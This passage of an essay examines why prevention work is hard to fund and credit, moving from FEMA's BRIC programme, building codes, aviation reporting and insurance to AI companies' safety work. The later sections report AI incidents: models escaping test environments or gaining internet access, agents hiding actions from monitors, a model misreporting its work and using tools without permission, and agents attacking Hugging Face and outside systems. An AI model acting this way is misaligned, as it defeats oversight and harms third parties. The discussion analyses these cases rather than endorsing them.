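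FEMA used the money for a competitive grant programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), and a 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that applicants in the first four rounds asked for more than three times the $4.8 billion available. State and local officials evidently want prevention when the federal government pays most of the cost. Applicants also generally had to show that the damage avoided would exceed the cost, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. That requirement offers some protection against waste.

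BRIC was slow, however. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but it had paid out only $62 million and completed the paperwork on 37 projects, according to GAO figures quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). After five years the programme's supporters had few finished flood works to show, let alone floods that the works had stopped.

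FEMA cancelled BRIC on 4 April 2025, calling it "wasteful and ineffective", and members of both parties in Congress objected. CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* found that two-thirds of the counties losing money had voted for President Trump in 2024. That is somewhat less than their share by number of counties, since he carried more than four-fifths of all American counties, although the article describes the effect on his supporters as disproportionate. The finding still shows that he was willing to cut prevention in many places that had voted for him.

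A group of states sued in July. Three weeks after the Texas flood, FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program". NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025) notes that in December a spokesperson called any suggestion that the agency had ended BRIC a lie, although the agency had told the same outlet in April that it was doing so. The denials may have been a legal tactic, but they suggest that nobody wanted to be known for cancelling flood protection after a deadly flood.

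| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The judge temporarily bars FEMA from spending BRIC money on anything else |
| 11 December 2025 | He rules the cancellation unlawful and orders FEMA to reverse it |
| 9 February 2026 | FEMA's deadline to appeal passes, with no apparent steps to revive the programme |
| 6 March 2026 | The judge orders FEMA to invite applications within 21 days |
| 25 March 2026 | FEMA offers $1 billion for two years' grants |

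The appeal deadline comes from Mother Jones' *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026), and most of the other dates come from the Congressional Research Service.

By November 2026 the programme was open again, but little money was reaching projects. FEMA had made no new awards between April 2025 and March 2026, and GAO put the backlog at $2.2 billion. In the CBS News report *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*, emergency managers said that FEMA had not approved any of California's pending BRIC projects that year and that some communities had given up. A GAO director said some projects had doubled in price. FEMA was inviting more applications, and that month it also offered $400 million to reduce flooding (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*).

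The 2018 rule therefore protected the money better than the projects. Because Congress had written prevention into law, the states had grounds to sue, and the judge could stop FEMA from using the funds elsewhere. But he did not order it to approve any particular grant, and he left the agency free to replace BRIC with another programme. The law also allows but does not require the president to set money aside, and the Congressional Research Service found no new set-aside for BRIC after March 2025. Congress could make the transfer automatic and give FEMA a deadline for each application, much as it did with drug reviews. Without a deadline, delay is an easy way to cut prevention, because the harm from a late flood wall isn't visible until there is a flood.

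### Building codes

With a building code, a town doesn't have to find money for prevention every year. The builder pays once, the cost is hidden in the price of the house, and the owner doesn't have to believe in the danger. The code also protects neighbors, because a house that catches fire can ignite the one next door.

The evidence for building codes is unusually good because the same disaster hits old and new houses side by side. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compared homes on the same streets in the path of American wildfires. A Californian house built after the state tightened its code in 2008 was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. Where no such code applied, newer houses did not do much better than old ones, so general improvements in construction are unlikely to explain the difference.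 Homes close to the newer houses were also a little less likely to burn down.

Passing a building code still takes a focusing event. California's rules followed the Oakland fire of 1991, and Florida adopted a statewide code after Hurricane Andrew destroyed thousands of houses in 1992. Once passed, a code can keep working long after people have forgotten the event that prompted it.

### Reporting near misses in aviation

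In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after making a similar mistake about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, makes near misses visible. Pilots report them to NASA, which removes the pilots' names before sharing what happened. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots who want to avoid blame for a mistake therefore have a reason to report it.

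Pilots and others have sent in more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that the arrangement overcame their reluctance. It is much harder to establish whether it prevented crashes. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained better simulators, more reliable engines and instruments that warn of high ground. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or just that people are more willing to report.

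### Making someone pay for the risk

Insurance can reward prevention with lower premiums this year, even when the main benefit is years away. Under the federal Community Rating System, residents of towns that do more to limit flood damage get up to 45% off their flood insurance. *Determining the effects of the FEMA Community Rating System program on flood losses in the United States* (Highfield and Brody, 2017) found lower losses in towns that took part. However, careful towns are more likely to join, so the discount may explain only part of the difference. Premiums can encourage prevention only if they reflect the risk, but federal flood insurance long charged many owners too little.

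States have a similar problem. Texas pays $37 million of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, or about 2%, and federal money covers the rest, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). Each dollar of that spending Texas prevents therefore saves the state about two cents. The Trump administration wants states to pay more, which should in theory give them a stronger reason to prevent damage.

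The threat has to be believable, though. In October 2026 FEMA refused aid to individual Texans after the July floods. Texas appealed, and by 2 November the president had approved the aid in 20 counties, including Kerr, according to Texas Public Radio's *Additional federal disaster assistance available in Texas following the summer’s severe weather* (2026). Gasper and Reeves estimate that presidents lose votes when they refuse disaster requests, so a state can reasonably expect federal aid. Until the approval, flooded households went without the money, although they had no say over how much Texas spent on prevention.

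### Separate funds

A separate fund keeps prevention from competing with schools and roads in every budget. Virginia has funded flood protection this way since 2021, with money that power companies pay for the right to emit carbon dioxide. The fund has awarded more than $325 million, and in late 2026 the state offered another $200 million, double the 2025 amount, according to Shore Daily News' *Virginia opens $200 million in flood preparedness funding; applications due March 1*.

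But one governor, Glenn Youngkin, took Virginia out of the carbon scheme, and the money returned in full only after his successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a law to rejoin it. Like BRIC's income, the fund's was protected from yearly budget fights, but a single executive decision could cut it off. The $325 million shows that a separate source of income can pay for flood projects, but the damage they avoid can be measured only as storms test them.

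## How do these incentives affect AI risk work in companies and governments?

Companies that build advanced AI do much of the work of preventing it from causing harm. Du Pont bore most of the cost of its own broken pumps, but an AI model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms people who never dealt with its developer. AI companies may therefore do too little prevention, both because its benefits are hard to see and because many of them go to strangers.

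The table covers four kinds of AI risk work that succeed when nothing goes wrong. Alignment training means teaching a model to follow its users' intentions and act in line with human values.

| Work | Who pays | Who benefits | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws before release | The developer | Users, and anyone an attacker could reach through the model | The repairs the developer chooses to publish |
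| Safeguards that deter misuse | The developer, and honest users whose requests a filter wrongly blocks | Possible victims, mostly strangers | Whether testers can get past the safeguard, but not who gave up |
| Alignment training | The developer | Users, and the public if the model acts on its own | How the model behaves, but not how it would have behaved without the training |
| Delaying or cancelling a release | The developer, its investors and waiting customers | Everyone the model might have harmed | The missing product, and what rivals sell in the meantime |

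Prevention leaves the best evidence when someone finds and fixes a specific flaw. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. Someone had corrected the mistake in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but nobody had released a new version. Brotli now has updated versions and a public record of the flaw, so anyone can confirm that this prevention work dealt with a real problem.

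Other repairs are harder to confirm. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. Among other weaknesses, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the patches.

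Deterrence is harder still to measure, because a company can count the requests its filters block but not the people who never tried. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead measures how well it finds jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would find them at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme combined, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and then moved it to a page of former goals. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result itself. Finding more jailbreaks is still real progress, but it doesn't show how many attackers the safeguards deterred.

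### Who gets credit for a safer product?

Two interview studies describe this kind of work before the recent growth in spending on AI. Most interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which covers problems such as bias and privacy, so their experience is only a rough guide to work on catastrophic risks.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019. The interviewees most often described employers that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Most also said they had no measure that captured the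 effect of their work.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in 25 interviews. Companies rewarded teams for launching products and raising figures such as revenue or monthly users, so safety checks lost out to deadlines, much as maintenance does in the capability trap. At a company that earned its money from user engagement, one intern's team had to prove that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Another employee left his job because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it.

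Both studies recruited interviewees partly through personal referrals, and many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews therefore can't show how common these experiences were. But Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about responsible AI. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a team at their company working on it.

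In 2023, OpenAI tried to protect prevention from this competition for resources. In July it formed a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had not said how much it would provide in any one year, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether it was keeping its promise.

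In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The senior leaders may matter more than the total number of staff moved, because many of the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the skills to find a problem but lacked the authority to delay a launch.

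These numbers don't show what share of Anthropic's staff now works on safety, and the amount of work is growing too. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

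Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required. The rule was meant to settle the conflict between safety and speed in advance, but Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

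Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million in lost business and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $100 billion of damage.

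- The pause avoids an expected 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion of damage, which is twice its cost.
- If the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected saving is $200 million. The pause leaves it $300 million worse off.
- If a rival's model would cause the accident anyway in half the cases where the pause would have prevented it, the expected saving to everyone falls to $500 million. The pause then only breaks even.

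Out of 100 such pauses, 98 would come when no accident would have happened anyway, one would fail to prevent an accident, and one would prevent an accident. Investors would see the $500 million loss every time, but nobody could tell which pause had prevented the accident.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the argument in Anthropic's policy that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. The argument is that the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. That could be true, but it depends on how much a careful developer's research protects people from other developers' models. Every developer that considers itself careful can make the same argument, so all of them may keep developing AI even if each would prefer a joint pause.

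This reasoning overlooks how the old pledge affected decisions inside the company. While it stood, an executive who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards had to explain why the company was breaking its word, whereas now an executive who wants to pause has to justify the lost revenue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that others had relied on the promises and that breaking them made future agreements between companies and with governments harder. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, and accepts that the original policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, an idea that later entered state law.

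Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a safety roadmap and risk reports that outside experts would review. Outsiders can learn more from these than from a pledge that might never take effect, but a company can accurately report a danger and continue anyway.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The disadvantage to OpenAI was easy to see. The news broke just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

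Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less prone to "laziness" than earlier ones. But it misrepresented its actions to users more often and used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against this unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

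Nobody can measure the harm the release would have done. The model might have caused a serious attack, or it might have annoyed some customers for a week until OpenAI corrected it. The internal tests show that the fault existed, but not what it would have led to outside the laboratory. In the invented example, nobody could show even that the danger existed.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI would have received part of the benefit in the form of a better product. The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed knew that appealing to product quality worked well. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make "a better product".

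Fear of blame probably played a part too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. With Jain's test results on file, an executive who approved the release could hardly have claimed ignorance if it went wrong, and would have been open to blame, like a regulator who had approved a dangerous drug.

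The case is good evidence that a company will give up a planned release when its own tests reveal a fault and outsiders are watching, but it is much weaker evidence about faults that no test has found or harm that nobody could trace to the company.

OpenAI also lost less than the word "cancelled" suggests, although *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) and other news reports used it. The company intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Its separate training pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

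### Can a company profit from holding back?

Anthropic had dropped its pledge nine months earlier, but on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

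Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher. This counts against the idea that shareholders always punish a delay, but one day's price is weak evidence that they reward safety. Investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours, which the company did not confirm, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. They may also have taken the delay as a sign that the company was far enough ahead to wait.

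In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a general argument for why companies can benefit from investing in safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

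This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but points out that applicants have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. Rival firms could then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also objects that leading the "race to the top" requires Anthropic to stay near the front in building more powerful AI, which encourages everyone else to go faster.

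Customers also differ in how much caution they want. A bank might pay more for a cautious model, but the US defence department, a very large customer, wanted fewer restrictions. On the day Anthropic announced its February revision, the defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, which ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities.

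Legal liability would help address harm to outsiders. In the invented example, the company would choose to pause if it expected to bear at least half the damage instead of a fifth. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety alone. A company can't pay for damage far beyond what it owns, and victims can't sue unless they can trace the harm. Courts also act after an accident, which is too late if it is a catastrophe.

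Sceptics suspect that much of this activity is marketing. Ali and colleagues discuss the older charge of "ethics washing", which means exaggerating a company's interest in fair AI. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a natural gap between two rounds of training. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. Accounts also differed over what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while Amodei's statement about the six weeks concerns pretraining.

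A company can advertise a precaution it sincerely believes in, so publicity is weak evidence for or against sincerity. A claim is more credible when it would be difficult or expensive for an insincere company to make. A company gives up almost nothing by announcing a six-week delay if its computers were going to be busy with other work. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models is expensive, and those people would know whether it happened. Anthropic has also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and they could confirm whether a pause took place.

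Amodei suggests a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, which gives a rough idea of how far a company will go alone.

### Public institutes and private funders

Governments can pay for prevention that no company would find profitable. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. It grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Anthropic raised about 8,000 times as much, $81 billion, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Neither government body began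 with the power to block a release, and both have relied on developers to give them access voluntarily.

The institutes can't easily publicize their best work. Publishing the details of a new way to extract weapons advice from a model would help attackers, but without details a finance minister has little reason to renew the budget. The institutes can say more once the developer has repaired the flaw. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day.

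That record of prevention is unusually clear, but the company published it and could choose what to include. An institute that depends on a developer for access may also hesitate to embarrass that developer. METR and Redwood had one advantage when they reported on OpenAI in October 2026, because they could tell readers which repairs they had not checked.

Private donors face neither voters nor shareholders, so they can more easily wait years for results. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research in 2025. But donors still have to decide which grants to renew, and published papers are easier to count than accidents that didn't happen. Donors may therefore favour research over the routine work of checking and repairing systems, which mostly takes place inside companies they don't control.

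### Why is AI harder than Y2K?

The Y2K repairs are an encouraging precedent, because companies spent heavily on a failure that had mostly not happened yet. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong forum post that draws on Thomas's account, expresses the hope that preventing disaster from advanced AI will go as well. It also lists reasons the repairs went better than the response to COVID-19, but none of them applies to work on AI risk. The Y2K problem had a fixed end date, it didn't adapt to the repairs, and anyone could see what would happen without them by changing a clock.

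Without a deadline, companies can always argue for leaving the work until the next model. They can set their own deadlines. Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January 2027, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it also plans a policy on the speed of AI development by the middle of that month. But companies can move the deadlines they set, unlike the fixed Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000.

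Programmers also knew what a repaired system looked like, and a payroll program that could read four-digit years stayed repaired. AI developers can't count on this. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, improved on one fault but got worse on others. People who want to misuse a model also look for ways around each new safeguard, and every new model needs checking again.

Tests of AI are less conclusive than Y2K tests for the same reason. Chrysler turned its clocks forward and saw the failure it was trying to prevent. When OpenAI's agents tried to escape, they found flaws that OpenAI could fix, but if a later attempt found nothing, it would show only that those agents had failed, and a more capable model might still succeed.

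The biggest difference between AI risk and the Y2K bug is in the commercial incentives. In 1999, nobody made money from two-digit years, and a company that repaired its systems kept its existing business. In AI, customers often pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in a company's software can help the company fix them or help an attacker break in.

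The pressure that auditors put on companies over Y2K could carry over more easily. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and auditing of advanced AI. But auditors need a standard, and the one for Y2K was simple: a system either handled the year 2000 or failed. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed said that engineers who were given tools for measuring fairness had asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer.

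## How do quiet periods and public incidents affect support for AI risk work?

There is no agreed test of whether an AI system is safe, so people often judge a warning by what happens next. Critics may accuse a company of raising a false alarm if it holds back a model and no harm follows, while precautions gain supporters after an AI system breaks into somebody's computers. These reactions are not reliable guides to the danger, because a quiet year can result from good prevention and an incident can draw attention to the wrong risk.

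### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released one about a twelfth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and fake or abusive posts on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, so the warning was milder than many people remember.

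OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. It monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but said they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

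The delay can explain the lack of harm only while it kept such models out of reach. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing its own, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that other developers had released larger ones since August. From November anyone could download the original. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that people had similar fears about AI before the 2020 American election, which did not come true either. A mistaken forecast therefore explains the outcome better than prevention does. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give society time to adapt, but it is hard to know whether anyone used the time that way.

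The mistake was mostly about how soon people would misuse such models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed in 2019 that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published the stories. This closely resembles the misuse OpenAI had described seven years earlier, though the operatives had a far more capable model.

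### AI deception in the 2024 elections

Many more people made predictions about the 2024 elections, and they were much less cautious. *Don't Panic Yet* quotes a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon", and Calvet-Bademunt quotes Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, comparing deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of something that never happened.

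Governments and companies took precautions. Tuquero (2024) reports in *‘Not the AI election’* that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns. Federal regulators banned AI-generated voices in automated phone calls. Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI blocked images of real people. Both companies said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates.

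The best-known deepfake of the American campaign was a phone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Its maker said it took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it on that scale. Other misinformation was common, but most of it didn't involve AI.

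Some of the experts Tuquero interviewed credited the precautions, including Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who thought detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered. The refused requests show that people wanted such images, but they don't show how many would have used them to deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives better evidence of deterrence. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their AI use obvious, or to use AI for promotion, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

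Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong case that the forecast was wrong. They looked at 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39. For each of the other 39, they estimated that somebody could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. If AI isn't needed to mislead voters, keeping it from propagandists won't protect voters much. The main weakness of this evidence is that the list includes only cases somebody noticed, so it would omit a deepfake that fooled everyone.

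*Don't Panic Yet* adds that political persuasion is difficult on any subject, not just AI. One review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

### A second test in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a better test, because there was much more AI and the safeguards still had serious gaps. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reported that experts feared deepfakes and misinformation would fill the campaign. Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute where Ahmed works, found that most chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video,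 even their own.

The election still passed without major disruption. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, won despite an ad that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon. The experts were right about the amount of AI in the campaign, but those who expected it to overturn results were apparently wrong.

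The midterms don't settle the matter. Many of the ads were too absurd to fool anyone, and a small effect would be hard to see in a Democratic landslide. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that officials or companies might have quietly stopped some foreign interference, and that its targets have reason to keep quiet about it. The ads are also not evidence of what a chatbot could do in a long private conversation with a voter. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) had warned that the calm of 2024 was a success but should not be mistaken for stability. Still, a mistaken forecast so far explains the elections better than prevention does. Deterrence played some part among people the authorities could identify and punish.

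### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview is harder to judge. The concern was that a model so good at finding software flaws would help attackers as much as defenders, so Anthropic let selected organizations use it to find and repair flaws before the public got anything similar. Less harm followed than some people had feared.

This kind of prevention can leave records, as the repair of Brotli did. A list of serious flaws that defenders found with the model and fixed would show that the danger was real, but not that criminals would have found the same flaws. A better test will come when other developers release equally capable models to everyone. If attacks then increase mainly against software that nobody had checked with Mythos, the head start was useful. If attacks hardly increase anywhere, Anthropic probably overestimated the danger.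 It is too early to tell whether the head start prevented attacks or the forecast was wrong.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that AI may cause harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades and gave institutions time to adapt. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

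On this view, repeated false alarms are evidence about the people who raise them. Kapoor and Narayanan list fears of AI misinformation in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model, and in 2024, when AI photo editing became available on ordinary phones. They add that in 1912 the US Congress considered a bill to ban altering photographs of people without their consent. *Don't Panic Yet* describes the election warnings as part of a recurring cycle of panics over new technology. Gabriel's complaint about German virologists also applies, since nothing can disprove a warning if every quiet outcome counts as a success.

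If developers release ten powerful models and none causes a disaster, how strongly that record counts against a warning depends on what the warning claimed.

- If each release had a 30% chance of disaster, ten quiet releases in a row would have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The record counts heavily against anyone who gave that estimate.
- If each had a 2% chance, the probability would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The record says very little about that estimate, and a 2% chance of a great disaster could still justify expensive precautions.

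Many warnings are also about future systems, and a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave. But someone can give this reply about every new model, each time moving the predicted danger to the next one. The sceptics are right that a warning is hard to test if it gives neither a date nor a level of capability.

The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor say AI spreads slowly in medicine and other dangerous fields partly because regulators and cautious users hold it back. Precautions may therefore be part of the reason these fields have not had disasters, although these are ordinary precautions that the sceptics support.

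### Predictions that could separate the two views

Both sides could commit themselves before the results are known.

| What to look at | If precautions are preventing harm | If people overestimated the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model as capable as one that another company withheld | Serious misuse rises within months | Misuse hardly changes |
| Some services or countries have weaker safeguards than similar ones elsewhere | They suffer clearly more harm | They suffer about as much |
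| Outside experts examine the attempts that safeguards blocked | Many would have worked | Most were trivial or would have failed anyway |

GPT-2 fits the right-hand column, since little changed once everyone had it. For the other comparisons, forecasters would need to say in advance what counts as serious misuse and how long to wait for it. They would also need to account for fixes made in the meantime, which could keep misuse low even if the original danger was real.

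Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. It would count against their view if hospitals and courts handed most important decisions to AI within a few years. A disaster caused by a system that ordinary controls could not contain would count against it even more, but nobody should release a dangerous model to test the view.

### The incidents of 2026

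In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In other incidents that year, agents accessed outside systems without permission, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

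Politicians responded quickly, and by 24 July members of both American parties were backing a bill on emergency shutdowns, according to АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a report published on a Russian political news site. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

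Pollsters found wide support for caution:

- Half of voters said AI was moving too fast, as Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on 16 September.
- Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September.
- In a poll reported on 2 October in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
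- On 8 October the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64%. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

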